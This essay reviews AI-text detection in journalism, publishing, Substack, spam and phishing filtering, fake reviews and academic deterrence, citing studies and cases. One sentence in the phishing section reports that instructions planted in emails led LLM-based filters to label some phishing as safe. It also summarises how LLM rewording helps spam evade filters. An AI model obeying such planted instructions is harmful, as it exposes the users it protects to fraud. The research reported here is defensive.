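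NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tracks sites that publish AI-written articles with little human oversight. According to CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026), Pangram announced a deal with NewsGuard in spring 2026. Detectors suit this job better than most other jobs because a site provides many texts to test. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written articles, and NewsGuard checks 50 such articles from one site. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more wrong flags is less than one in ten billion. The errors won't be independent if one person writes the whole site in a style the detector tends to mistake for AI, but that is easy to investigate.

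In their audit, Russell and colleagues came across an outlet whose articles Pangram consistently rated AI-generated, and they could find no information about any of its staff. They also found that AI text was more common in reworded versions of other papers' stories (14%) than in exact copies (3%), which would fit with some outlets using an LLM to rewrite other people's work.

A high share of flagged articles shows how a site produces them, but not whether they are false or whether anyone edits them. A sports club that has an LLM write up its match results would have as high a share flagged as a site that invents celebrity deaths. Someone still has to read the articles before an advertiser stops advertising on the site or a search engine delists it.

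### Submissions and invented freelancers

Magazines that accept work from anyone felt the effects of LLMs early. The science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* received about 1,100 submissions a month in 2021 and twice as many by February 2023, when its editor, Neil Clarke, temporarily closed it to submissions. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026) explains that many people seemed to have pasted the magazine's guidelines into a chatbot and sent in the result. Newspapers have since received similar surges of letters to the editor.

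In NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), Clarke said his workload has risen by about 30%. He doesn't run manuscripts through a detector himself, but he thinks some of the tools could help overwhelmed editors who check the findings. He thinks editors who suspect a submission is AI-written should reject it without accusing the writer.

News editors must also consider that a freelancer may not exist. In 2025 Business Insider and WIRED removed essays published under the name Margaux Blanchard. A Press Gazette headline attributed the case to an "AI hoaxer". A detector might have flagged such essays, but it can't establish whether a writer is real. A video call, a phone call to someone quoted, or a search for the town where a story takes place can help with that, and these checks would also catch a hoaxer who writes without AI. Some fake experts may reach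 reporters through services that match journalists with sources. One such service, Qwoted, announced a partnership with Pangram in August 2025.

Guest opinion pieces are harder to deal with because the writer is usually real and often well known. *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* reports that Pangram rated an August 2026 column in the *Washington Post* 100% AI-written. Its author, the Dartmouth provost Santiago Schnell, said the essay came from his own thinking and that he had used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check the grammar. He added that the *Post* had edited it several times.

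If that account is right, the opinion readers got was Schnell's, but an LLM had influenced its wording, perhaps more than he realised. Whether this matters depends on the newspaper's rules about AI use, which most newspapers haven't published. Russell and colleagues suggest that opinion editors ask for a statement about AI use with each submission and say publicly what AI use they accept. A detector could then help an editor decide whom to ask for more detail.

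### Withdrawn novels

In March 2026 Hachette cancelled the American edition of *Shy Girl*, a horror novel by Mia Ballard, and discontinued the British edition, which it had published in autumn 2025. Ballard had originally self-published the book. The *New York Times*, quoted in The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books*, described it as apparently the first commercial novel that a major publisher had pulled over evidence of AI use.

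Readers raised the alarm about the horror novel *Shy Girl* long before its publisher, Hachette, did. They had scrutinised its prose on Reddit and in a long YouTube video, according to The A.V. Club's *Hachette yanks horror novel Shy Girl from shelves*. Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026) reports that Hachette removed the book from its website shortly after the *Times* approached it with evidence. Hachette says it decided to cancel the book before the *Times* published its article, according to Somers's *Hachette Cancels ‘Shy Girl’ For Being AI Generated* (2026). Pangram's flag was part of the reason for the withdrawal, according to The Atlantic's *America Has a Pangram Problem*, but Hachette also investigated the book itself and concluded that AI had generated large portions of it.

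Ballard told the *Times* that her writing was original and that a friend who edited the book had used generative AI without her knowledge. She said she was pursuing legal action and that her name was "ruined for something I didn't even personally do". Hachette requires its authors to disclose AI use, but by her account Ballard didn't know there was any to disclose. If her account and Hachette's conclusion are both correct, the public blamed the wrong person even though the detector was right about the text.

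In July 2026 Jerry Falade, a doctoral student in Texas, lost a two-book deal with Macmillan's Minotaur Books, reportedly worth $2.4 million. Falade's agents withdrew the debut crime novel, saying they had asked about AI use earlier and could no longer substantiate what Falade had told them. The agency indicated that parts of Falade's account had changed. Falade said the story, characters, structure and voice were his own, and cited time-stamped drafts, notes and dated WhatsApp messages. According to SmarterArticles, nobody involved said a machine had written the book.

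In November 2026 the agent Sara O'Keefe withdrew *Wild Horse Country*, a first novel by Kathryn O'Connor Mertens. Entangled Text's *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026) reports that a British publisher's Pangram scan had suggested the book might be AI-generated, and that the deals now being unwound include a two-book sale in Germany. In The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* (2026), O'Connor Mertens denies using AI and says she has drafts, handwritten notes and research to show that she wrote the novel. In a letter to colleagues, which Kathleen Schmidt reposted on Substack, O'Keefe confirms that the author had shared eleven drafts and a notebook of plans, but writes that there was still a "significant question-mark" over the novel.

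Schmidt asks why Pangram flagged the book if two other detectors didn't. Pangram may have been wrong, or the other two may have missed something. NPR describes a study of four detectors on 160 academic papers in which Pangram was the most consistently accurate, catching 37 of the 40 papers that mixed human and AI text. Passing two weaker detectors would therefore be only weak evidence in the author's favour. Eleven dated drafts would be much better evidence if they show the book developing. A publisher could also run its detector on the drafts. If the early ones pass and the last one doesn't, the publisher should ask who edited the book in between.

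A detector is also more likely to wrongly flag part of a text if the text is long. A 100,000-word novel contains about 330 passages of 300 words. If a detector wrongly flags one human-written passage in 10,000, it will flag at least one passage in about 3% of novels by honest authors. A publisher should therefore find out how much of a manuscript the detector flagged, and where, before telling anyone else about the result.

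Book industry researcher Rachel Noorda asked Publishers Weekly how authors who haven't used AI will prove that their writing is human. Several agents want authors and publishers to discuss AI use earlier. Penguin Random House has trained its editors to set limits with each author, which seems more useful than relying on contracts that demand "original" work. O'Keefe had asked O'Connor Mertens about AI before signing her, and the agency's contract prohibited it, but they had not agreed on what evidence would settle later doubts.

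### Substack's check for readers

Since 21 July 2026, Substack readers have been able to run Pangram on new posts, notes and comments of at least 100 words. Writer's Guide's *Is Substack's New AI-Detection Tool Good or Bad for Writers?* explains that writers can turn off the check for any post, and readers then see "AI detection unavailable". Writers can also add a statement headed "How I make this", describing how they use AI.

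Substack's co-founder Chris Best objects to a mismatch between what readers expect and what they get, especially when they give their attention to something with no human thought behind it. He says the company doesn't object to people writing with AI or regard all of the results as bad. The detector Pangram can only partly address the mismatch, because it can't determine whether there was human thought behind the words. A writer can say whether there was, but readers have to take that on trust.

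Even a small error rate matters on a platform this large. At the 0.03% limit from Desai and colleagues' test, Pangram would wrongly flag up to 300 of every million human posts. A clean result on a short comment is also weak evidence that a person wrote it, because Pangram misses more AI text in short passages.

Tony Stubblebine, who runs Substack's competitor Medium, argues that AI detectors don't work, and that their failures hurt only honest writers because dishonest ones use humanisers. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the test results for Pangram. The second is partly right, since people determined to deceive readers have more reason to disguise AI text than people who use LLMs openly. But many people who paste in a chatbot's answer won't bother to disguise it, and Pangram caught nearly all the humanised text in at least one test.

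Some readers will assume that a writer who turns the check off has something to hide, even if the writer did so because they distrust detectors. The check may still wrongly flag writers who leave it on, and the most useful thing Substack could add is a way for them to attach a reply to the result.

### Private screening and public accusation

An editor checking a submission and a reader posting a screenshot may use the same detector, but a mistake has very different consequences in the two cases.

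| | Private screening | Public accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | An editor, agent or client | Anyone who can read the text |
| What else they can find out | They can ask for drafts and talk to the writer | Usually only what the writer has published |
| What follows an error | A lost sale or job, sometimes without explanation | Lasting damage to the writer's name |
| What the writer can do | Ask for another look, or submit elsewhere | Publish a denial and evidence, or go to court |

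Private screening does less damage, but the writer may never learn that it happened. The ghostwriter Sally McGraw found out when a prospective client told her that several detectors had flagged her writing sample, which she says she wrote entirely herself. McGraw believes she lost the larger job of writing a book proposal because of the flags. The client told NPR that the results weren't the deciding factor and that she chose another writer for experience and fit. McGraw now avoids em dashes and certain words, and sometimes leaves out commas, hoping her writing will look more human.

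A writer rejected by one editor can normally try another. That works less well if every editor uses the same detector, because a style that triggers it once will probably trigger it again. The Atlantic observes that basically every recent, high-profile accusation of AI writing started with the detector Pangram. Pangram's accuracy is a good reason for its popularity, but it still makes some mistakes, and it could wrongly flag the same few writers at one publisher after another.

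Older detectors were especially prone to wrongly flagging published books. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told NPR that detectors based on predictability can flag a text because it was in an LLM's training data. That may be why, in late 2022, a detector labelled a passage from Janelle Shane's 2019 book about AI machine-written with 98.7% confidence. A publisher that tests such a detector on its old titles could overestimate how often it will wrongly flag new manuscripts.

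Public accusations of AI use often begin with much less evidence than an editor would have. When readers suspected that an essay in the *New York Times*'s "Modern Love" column was AI-generated, they had only the text and a detector's result. Harrison Dupré stresses in *New York Times Accused of Running AI-Generated Article* that nothing is proven. The Authors Guild said in May 2026 that using detectors creates an environment "reminiscent of witch hunts". The writer Derek Thompson raised the same fear in Semafor's *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram* (2026), although he thinks AI slop is worth cleaning up.

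Pangram's chief executive, Spero, has taken part in these accusations. *The Problem with AI Detector Companies* (Requarth, 2026) describes how he posted Pangram's verdicts on named journalists on social media. Two years earlier, Spero had co-written a technical report that strongly discouraged using the detector as the sole judge of academic integrity. Requarth objects that the company co-writes research, stirs up alarm about the findings and then sells the remedy. After talking to independent computer scientists, he withdrew part of his criticism and accepted that Pangram is quite accurate on fully AI-generated text. He still opposes the public call-outs, even if the detector is accurate.

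Requarth also reports that James Taranto of the *Wall Street Journal* re-tested three of the paper's op-eds that the newspaper audit had listed as AI-generated.

| Writer | Researchers' database | Taranto's re-test | Writer's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blum | Mixed | 100% human | Checks grammar with ChatGPT but doesn't paste its output into drafts |
| Spencer | AI-generated | 44% AI | Doesn't use AI, but shows drafts to friends |
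| Saphier | Mixed | 100% AI | Sometimes pasted in AI-edited text, but has stopped |

Taranto concluded that such inconsistent results discredit any accusation based on Pangram. That goes too far, since Saphier's account includes AI-edited text. But if Spencer's account is accurate, both verdicts on Spencer's article were wrong. The detector may have changed between the tests, or the copies may have differed slightly. Either would matter little in a count of 186,000 articles but a great deal to a person whose name appears beside a label. Russell told Taranto that the researchers report trends and do not accuse anyone, but publishing a searchable database of individual articles made it easy for others to make accusations.

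Slate's *AI Detectors Won't Save Us*, a podcast episode about a dispute over the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize, raises the objection that nobody can ever be sure about a particular text. No evidence gives certainty, but an editor can often get closer to it than a single score allows, for example by running the detector on the writer's older work. Russell and colleagues did this with about 20,000 articles by ten reporters, most of them veterans, who each had several flagged articles. Pangram flagged almost none of their articles from before ChatGPT but 40% of those from 2025, so the reporters' natural style is unlikely to explain the flags. Many established journalists have an archive that could clear them or count against them in the same way, but a first-time novelist may have only school essays and old emails from before 2022.

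## Spam, phishing and fake reviews

A mail filter has to sort each message within seconds, and the recipient has often never heard of the sender. The filter can't settle doubts by phoning the author, as an editor can with a manuscript.

For years, bad writing made spam and phishing easier to catch. A Bayesian spam filter learns from labelled mail how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate messages, then combines the words of a new message into a score. Providers can also keep fingerprints of known spam, which lets them block most copies of a text sent to a million people. Recipients learned to distrust odd grammar. An LLM removes all of these clues, because it can write like a polite colleague and word every copy differently. OpenAI cited spam and phishing among its concerns when it held back GPT-2 in 2019. It was natural to hope that filters could replace the lost clues by detecting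 machine-written text.

### How much LLMs help attackers

Josten and Weis (2024), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, tested whether rewording gets spam past SpamAssassin, a widely used free filter. They had GPT-3.5 reword spam that the filter had caught, which cost 0.17 cents per email. In one version of the test, 101 of 137 reworded emails (73.7%) got through. Replacing individual spam-like words with milder ones got at most 0.4% through.

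The 73.7% applies only to emails stripped of most of their headers, the lines that record details such as a message's route. Josten and Weis removed these to isolate the effect of the wording. But without them, SpamAssassin missed 91% of the original spam even before an LLM reworded it, compared with 38% with them. With the original headers, only 107 of 1,135 reworded emails (9.4%) got through. The spam was also almost 20 years old, so neither figure is a good estimate for today's mail. Rewording clearly defeats a filter that has little besides the wording to work with, but even this old-fashioned filter got much of its evidence from elsewhere.

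A phishing email has to get past spam filters and also fool the person who reads it. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent test emails to 101 volunteers, recruited around universities, who were expecting targeted marketing. Of those who got an ordinary scam email, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% of those who got an email that an LLM had tailored to them. Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rate for the LLM's emails could plausibly be between a third and three-quarters.

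Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) gives the same two percentages, 54% and roughly 12%, as click rates that "we are seeing" in AI-assisted and traditional phishing. It cites no study for them, and they very probably come from this experiment. A security team that plans around the 54% figure may therefore be relying on clicks by 13 or 14 people at a university. Microsoft also calls the difference a 450% increase, but going from 12% to 54% is an increase of 350%.

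A much larger experiment gives lower numbers. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (USENIX Security 2026), Czybik, Kouam and colleagues emailed about 7,700 people at a German university as part of its regular phishing training.

| Type of email | Clicked, Heiding and colleagues | Clicked, Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, by a person | 12% | 4.1% |
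| Generic, by an LLM | Not tested | 3.7% |
| Tailored by an LLM | 54% | 10.0% |
| Tailored by an LLM with human help | 56% | Not tested |
| Tailored by an expert | 54% | 24.2% |

The university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, and people might click more often without a warning. The 24.2% figure is based on 99 emails.

In both experiments, tailoring made the emails more effective, and an LLM's prose had no obvious advantage over a person's. LLMs matter because they make tailoring cheap. Czybik and colleagues spent about $0.03 on each tailored email, or roughly $0.30 per click, while their human expert spent seven minutes on each, or nearly half an hour per click. An attacker can therefore now afford to tailor emails to a whole organisation instead of a few executives. But the expert's emails had the highest click rate in the larger experiment, and even a perfect detector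 of machine writing would not have stopped them.

The university's commercial filter did no better, flagging one of the 3,949 emails the researchers tested it on. This result probably overstates how easily a real attack would get through, because the links led to a harmless training page, so a filter that follows links had nothing malicious to find. Czybik and colleagues also note that a filter could have caught their emails once someone had noticed the pattern in the sender names.

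### How much malicious mail LLMs write

*Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) complements experiments on what attackers could do by studying hundreds of thousands of real messages from February 2022 to April 2025. Products from the security company Barracuda had caught the messages, and the research team came from Barracuda, Columbia University and the University of Chicago.

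The researchers measured false positives on mail sent before ChatGPT came out. They also generated malicious emails with LLMs to see how many their detectors would catch. All three detection methods showed a steady rise in LLM-written mail after ChatGPT's release.

The headline figures come from the method with the most reliable flags and are presented as lower bounds. By April 2025, LLMs had written at least about 51% of the spam and at least about 14% of the business email compromise messages. Business email compromise is fraud in which someone impersonates a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment, typically by writing to a senior person such as a finance chief.

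Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* links the slower growth of AI-written text in business email compromise to the precision these attacks need. A criminal who sends a few carefully chosen messages gains less from automatic writing than one who sends millions. The detectors could also account for some of the difference from spam, since a fake request from the boss may be only two lines long and short texts are harder to classify.

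Attackers mostly used LLMs to polish their writing. The LLM-written emails were more formal than the human ones, had fewer grammatical errors and used more sophisticated language. They were no more urgent, although pressure to act quickly is a standard trick. The researchers also found groups of emails that appeared to be reworded versions of one message. Barracuda compares this to marketers testing several versions of an advert to see which gets the most clicks. Rewording would also help emails get past filters that look for repeated text, and Hao told TechRepublic, in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, that evading spam filters and fixing mistakes were among the attackers' main purposes.

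The 51% is a share of the spam that Barracuda caught, so the share among all spam is higher if LLM-written spam gets past filters more often than other spam. But the study also shows that filters still catch a great deal of LLM-written spam. Asaf Cidon, one of the study's leaders, said this isn't something to panic over yet, because there are still effective ways to counter text-only emails (Wang, 2025, *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*).

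The share has probably risen since. KnowBe4's *What AI Can't Hide When It Writes a Phishing Email* (2026) reports that 86% of phishing attacks over six months used AI. That figure isn't comparable with the other two because it counts attacks with any level of AI assistance. KnowBe4, which sells security training, also doesn't explain there how it measured AI use.

### How far a flag shifts the odds

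Even if LLMs write half of all spam, a detector of machine writing is not a good spam filter, because honest people use LLMs for their email too. Mimecast's *How ChatGPT Upended Email* (2024, later updated) describes a detector that the security company ran on a mix of 2,000 honest and malicious emails a month, up to March 2025. In the highest month, the detector rated up to 10% of them AI-written.

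Suppose a company receives 10,000 emails, 1,000 of them malicious, and LLMs wrote half of the malicious ones and a tenth of the honest ones. These shares are assumptions, roughly in line with the two studies. The detector catches 90% of LLM-written text and wrongly flags 1% of human text.

- Of the 1,000 malicious emails, it flags 450 that an LLM wrote and 5 that a person wrote.
- Of the 9,000 honest emails, it flags 810 that an LLM wrote and 81 that a person wrote.

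Only 455 of the 1,346 flagged emails (34%) are malicious. A company that blocked every flagged email would lose 891 legitimate messages and still let in 545 malicious ones. Many of the lost messages would come from people who had used an LLM to correct or translate their English.

By Bayes' rule, a flag multiplies the odds that an email is malicious by the ratio of the two flag rates. If q is the share of each kind of mail that LLMs wrote, s the share of LLM-written text that the detector catches and f its false positive rate, the ratio is

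$$\frac{q_{\text{bad}}\,s+(1-q_{\text{bad}})\,f}{q_{\text{good}}\,s+(1-q_{\text{good}})\,f}=\frac{0.455}{0.099}\approx 4.6$$

A better detector would hardly help, because the ratio is limited by how people use LLMs. Even a detector that made no errors would raise the ratio only to 5 (50% divided by 10%), and 36% of flagged emails would be malicious instead of 34%.

The ratio also falls as honest people use LLMs more. The table is for the same detector, again on the assumption that 10% of all mail is malicious.

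| Honest mail written by LLMs | Malicious mail written by LLMs | A flag multiplies the odds by | Flagged mail that is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 4.6 | 34% |
| 30% | 50% | 1.6 | 15% |
| 10% | 14% | 1.4 | 13% |
| 30% | 14% | 0.5 | 5% |

The 14% in the last two rows is the Columbia team's lower bound for business email compromise. If LLMs wrote 14% of those emails and 30% of honest mail, a flag would make an email less likely to be fraudulent, because fraudsters would be using LLMs less than honest senders. Real business email compromise is also much rarer than one email in ten, so the percentages in the last column would be far lower.

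A flag is more useful when other evidence already points to malice. If a suspicious sender has raised the chance of malice to 50%, a flag that multiplies the odds by 4.6 raises that chance to 82%, provided the two clues are unrelated.

### Checking the sender, the links and the intent

A clue is strong when honest emails almost never contain it. Suppose 30% of malicious emails link to a known phishing site, and one in 10,000 honest emails does. Finding such a link multiplies the odds that an email is malicious by 3,000.

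Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) review 56 studies of LLM-written phishing in *SoK*. They divide a phishing message into a false story, a request, pressure to comply, and a means of complying, such as a link. An LLM can improve the wording of the first three, but the message still has to ask for something and usually has to provide a way to comply.

Microsoft's *AI vs AI* (2025) describes an attack where detecting AI-written code mattered. On 18 August 2025 somebody used a small business's hijacked email account to send what looked like a shared PDF. The file was an SVG, an image format that can contain scripts, with its purpose hidden in long strings of business terms such as "revenue" and "shares". Microsoft's AI assistant for security analysts flagged the code as probably written by an LLM and listed five reasons, including long-winded names, needlessly elaborate structure and generic comments.

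Microsoft's filter blocked the attack because of signs that did not depend on who wrote the code. The sender addressed the email to their own address and hid the real recipients, the file was disguised as a different type, and it led to a site that Microsoft already linked to phishing. The judgment that an LLM wrote the code is also less certain than these signs, because nobody has confirmed it.

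Other checks work in the same way. Microsoft (2026) says its filter looks for lookalike web addresses and senders new to the recipient, and rechecks links when someone clicks them, because an attacker may make a page malicious only after the email arrives.

Attackers can get round these checks too. KnowBe4 found fake Microsoft 365 login pages on ordinary website-building services, where anyone can make a page with a text prompt and a free account. Such pages can pass a filter that relies on a site's reputation, because the service's address is respectable. Mail from a hijacked account can pass for a similar reason, since the account's earlier mail was honest. In such cases the filter has to consider what the sender wants the reader to do.

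LLMs are fairly good at detecting phishing emails. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) report in the journal version of their study, *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, that Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97% of phishing emails with no false positives. But only 18 of the 381 test emails were legitimate, so the true false positive rate could be as high as 15%, which would make a filter unusable.

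*Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 on different mixes of phishing and legitimate email. When half of the emails were phishing, the models classified 88% to 95% correctly. When only a tenth were, 34% to 84% of the emails they flagged were actually phishing, depending on the model and the instructions. This second test included only 20 phishing emails, and all three models are now old. The models also saw only the text of each email, without the sender information that a real filter has.

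The same study tested whether polishing helps phishing emails get past a filter that looks for intent. GPT-4o rewrote 189 phishing emails in professional business language. When models then checked the rewritten emails, GPT-4o missed 8, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 24 and Grok-3 missed none. Grok-3's score is less impressive because it wrongly flagged 24% of legitimate English emails in another part of the study. Rewording reduced detection far less here than it did for SpamAssassin without its headers.

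A filter can catch LLM-written phishing without being trained on LLM writing. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) describes a small model trained only on older phishing and legitimate mail. The model scored 91% on LLM-written phishing emails tailored to their targets, as measured by F1, which combines the share of phishing caught with the share of flags that are correct.

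Filters based on LLMs also have weaknesses. When Hasan and colleagues translated emails into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi, Claude Sonnet 4's false positive rate rose from 2% to 24%. An attacker can also write instructions in an email for the filter's LLM to treat it as safe. In one version of that test, this worked on between 1% and 12% of phishing emails. LLMs may also be too slow or expensive to check every message. Cloudflare, which runs an email security service, uses LLMs to find new kinds of malicious wording and then trains a smaller, faster model to block them.

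Some of the most effective measures against phishing don't require reading the email. In March 2026 Microsoft and its partners seized 330 web domains belonging to Tycoon2FA, a subscription service for criminals. At its peak, the service was behind about 62% of the phishing attempts Microsoft blocked. Microsoft says the seizure contributed to declines in several major phishing techniques over the following months. Czybik and colleagues recommend measures that limit the damage when somebody clicks a phishing link, such as requiring more than a password to log in and giving each account access only to what it needs.

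### Where signs of an LLM still help

Some security analysts do use signs of machine writing, mostly in an email's code. *Using AI signals within malicious email for attack detection and threat hunting* reports that these signs are useful for searching through mail and for strengthening other evidence. Wescott, whose employer Sublime Security sells email protection, had intended to write about how poorly they work. They still have limits, because most AI-generated email is harmless and the signs may vanish within weeks or months as attackers change their methods.

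One scam email about cloud storage contained the hidden comment "Styles removed as requested", evidently left over from a conversation with a chatbot. Other emails imitated Google's security alerts but had the word "Google" highlighted in yellow. According to Wescott, the attacker had searched their own inbox for a real alert, taken a screenshot with the search term highlighted, and given it to an LLM to copy. Detectors that analyse prose style would miss both clues.

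Wescott's published search rule shows how to use this kind of evidence. It matches a message only if the message has at least two signs of LLM-written code and a separate classifier labels it as an attempt to steal a password. The second condition excludes most honest newsletters designed with a chatbot. The rule would otherwise match many of them, because some of the signs, such as placeholder links that lead nowhere, are also common in legitimate templates.

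Phrases in the text itself are usually weaker evidence. Mimecast recommends that analysts look for wording such as "I hope this message finds you well", but many people wrote that long before ChatGPT. An introduction left over from a chatbot's reply is much stronger evidence. KnowBe4 found an extortion email that opened with a statement that the message was now "formatted and divided into sections".

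Such traces can also help investigators link related attacks. On one fake Google billing page, KnowBe4 found comments in Chinese explaining how the code avoided security scanners, and another comment that identified the Telegram account receiving the stolen data. If the same odd comments turn up on another page, the two pages probably share an author or a toolkit. The comments have to be unusual, though, because code that unrelated criminals generate with the same LLM will share its usual features. Netcraft, another security company, found signs of LLM use in the product descriptions on one group's fraudulent shopping sites.

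Detectors are also good for measuring trends, as in the Columbia study, and the results can inform security training. Much of this training still teaches people to look for spelling mistakes, but if LLMs write half of all spam, that advice will lead many people to trust the wrong emails. KnowBe4 recommends teaching staff to check the web address of a login page and to confirm unusual requests through another channel.

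### Reviews and comments

Whether an LLM wrote a text matters more for product reviews than for phishing emails. A phishing email does the same harm whoever writes it, but readers expect a review to describe a customer's own experience with a product they bought. If an LLM made up that experience, the review is worthless even if the product is good.

Detecting AI-written text is an imperfect way to find fake reviews, because a seller can pay people to write them by hand, and a real customer can ask an LLM to translate or tidy an honest review. Many reviews are also too short to classify well.

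A shopping site can look at everything one account has posted, or at all the reviews of one product, rather than judging each review alone. If a fifth of honest customers use an LLM to write up their reviews, about ten of a product's 50 honest reviews will sound like an LLM, so ten flags wouldn't be suspicious but forty would. The site also has records of who bought the product and when each account was created, and these are better evidence of whether a review is honest than its style is.

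Each comment on a public consultation or a political post is supposed to represent a person who holds the view. One campaigner can use an LLM to write a thousand comments, all in different words. A detector would flag these, but it would also flag a comment from a citizen who used an LLM to put a sincere objection into formal language. An agency that wants to know how many people object has to check that the commenters exist, for example by confirming an email address or phone number for each. A detector could help it choose which commenters to check more closely.

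## Whether an imperfect detector can still uphold a standard

A school that bans LLM-written essays, or a conference that wants papers by human authors, has to decide what to do about people who break the rule. Every detector will miss some of them and can wrongly flag people who followed it. Tax inspections make both kinds of mistake too, and few people would abolish them for that reason. But detectors have weaknesses that tax inspections don't, and some critics think no school should use one, however accurate it becomes.

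### A rule that nobody checks

If a lecturer bans LLMs but never checks, a student who obeys may spend ten hours on an essay and get no better a mark than a classmate who used an LLM and finished in ten minutes. The rule then mainly penalises the students who follow it. The pressure to break it also grows as more students do, because honest students' work has to compete with more LLM-written essays.

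An institution could drop its rule against AI use, as the University of Sydney has done for unsupervised assessments. This works where a supervised exam can test the same skill, but less well where people learn by doing the unsupervised writing. Jessica argues that it's very hard to teach people to think if they don't write down their own ideas. Conferences also can't supervise authors while they write their papers.

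Honest students are better off with a detector that catches only careless cheats than with no detector, provided they are rarely punished by mistake. They still have to compete with the careful cheats.

### Deterrence when the check makes mistakes

Suppose a student gains g, mostly in saved time, by handing in an LLM's essay. The university penalises students who do this with probability q and honest students with probability f, and the penalty costs a student L. On average, cheating is worth g − qL and honest work is worth −fL, so honesty pays when

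$$(q-f)\,L > g$$

The economist Ivan Png published the idea behind this formula in 1986, and Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, treat it as a basic result about law enforcement. In their version, the authorities catch someone with probability p, then mistakenly clear a guilty person with probability ε₁ or convict an innocent one with probability ε₂, so q = p(1 − ε₁) and f = pε₂. Wrongful penalties weaken deterrence because they make honesty less safe. If honest students are as likely to be punished as cheats, the threat of punishment gives them no reason to stay honest.

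Suppose the gain is 1 and the penalty is 20 at two imaginary universities. The first investigates every flag from a detector that flags 90% of LLM-written essays and 1% of honest ones. Its investigators uphold a third of the correct flags and a tenth of the wrong ones. The second punishes students on a flag alone, using a weak detector on essays that students have often disguised.

| | Investigates every flag | Punishes on a flag alone |
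|---|---|---|
| Chance of a penalty for cheating (q) | 30% | 6% |
| Chance of a penalty for honest work (f) | 0.1% | 2% |
| (q − f)L, to compare with a gain of 1 | 5.98 | 0.8 |
| Smallest penalty that deters | about 3.3 | 25 |
| Average loss to an honest student at that penalty | 0.003 | 0.5 |

Students gain by cheating at the university that relies on flags alone, but not at the one that investigates. The low catch rate is only part of the reason. If the first university never punished an honest student, the expected penalty for cheating would be 0.06 × 20 = 1.2, which is enough to deter. But because it also punishes some honest students, cheating adds too little to a student's expected penalty to deter them. The university could restore deterrence by raising the penalty above 25, but an honest student's expected penalty per essay would then be about half of what a cheat gains.

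The university that investigates could cut its penalty from 20 to 4 and still deter misuse, and it has a good reason to do so. Polinsky and Shavell note that when people dislike risk, the chance of fining the innocent can justify a much lower fine, because people who obey a law often far outnumber those who break it.

A detector that deters misuse can still be unfair to honest students. *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023) gives the example of an honest student who writes 70 essays for a degree. At a 1% false positive rate, a detector has a 50.5% chance of flagging that student at least once. Even at the university that investigates, where only one honest essay in a thousand leads to a penalty, about 7% of honest students would receive at least one penalty if the errors were independent. Eliminating those errors would raise the 5.98 in the table only to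 6, which gives a university that cares only about deterrence little reason to act. It should still eliminate them to protect honest students.

Experiments support the idea that punishing honest people encourages cheating. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, gave students in Milan the chance to take €10 from another student, with a €10 fine for theft. When every thief paid the fine and nobody else did, 29% stole. When half the thieves escaped the fine, 81% stole. When every thief and half of the honest students paid, 87% stole. In a second study with new students, the last two figures were 75% and 92%. In that study, wrongful fines led to more theft than letting thieves escape did, and Rizzolli and Stanca attribute the difference to an ordinary dislike of risk. Error rates of 50% are far above those of a good commercial detector, so a university can learn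 little from the size of the effect.

One objection to the theory, which Rizzolli and Stanca credit to Lando, is that convicting the wrong person for a real crime need not weaken deterrence. Someone who commits a burglary can still go to prison for somebody else's, so people face that risk whether or not they obey the law. A false flag, by contrast, punishes a student for a breach that never took place. The objection doesn't apply here, because a student who cheats on an essay no longer risks a false flag on it, since any flag would be correct.

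The theory also implies that a check without a penalty won't deter anyone who cares only about penalties. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, asked 21 people to write opinion pieces with a chatbot available, and warned about half of them that a detector would analyse the result, though nothing would happen to anyone it flagged. Both groups mostly pasted in the chatbot's words. On a scale where 1 means an exact copy, the unwarned writers averaged 0.98 and the warned ones 0.95. With so few writers, the study could have missed a modest effect, and the instructions had encouraged everyone to try the chatbot. The real cases are also compatible with the theory. Flags fell sharply in Reagle's class, where he gave zeros, while reviewers for the cancer journals kept using AI under a ban with no stated penalty.

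### When people can disguise the text

Students can also use a humaniser to hide that they used an LLM. Suppose this reduces the benefit of cheating by 0.2 and cuts the chance of a penalty to 3%. Even at the university that investigates every flag, disguised cheating is worth 1 − 0.2 − 0.03 × 20 = 0.2, compared with −0.02 for honest work. The policy would then deter only students who don't know about humanisers or don't want to use one.

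Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026), in *LLM Detection as an Intervention*, study this choice in a more general mathematical model. A writer decides how much of the work to give to an LLM and how much to edit the result. The detector reacts to one feature of the text, such as stock phrases, while readers care about several. The writer weighs the quality of the text against the effort of writing and editing it and the penalty for being flagged.

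One paper proves that a detector can lead some authors to use an LLM more, however severe the penalty. For example, a researcher might write unaided because LLM prose is full of stock phrases, but still use enough of them to trigger the detector. The researcher then has to edit those phrases out with or without an LLM. Since this editing removes the LLM's main drawback, the researcher may as well use it for its arguments.

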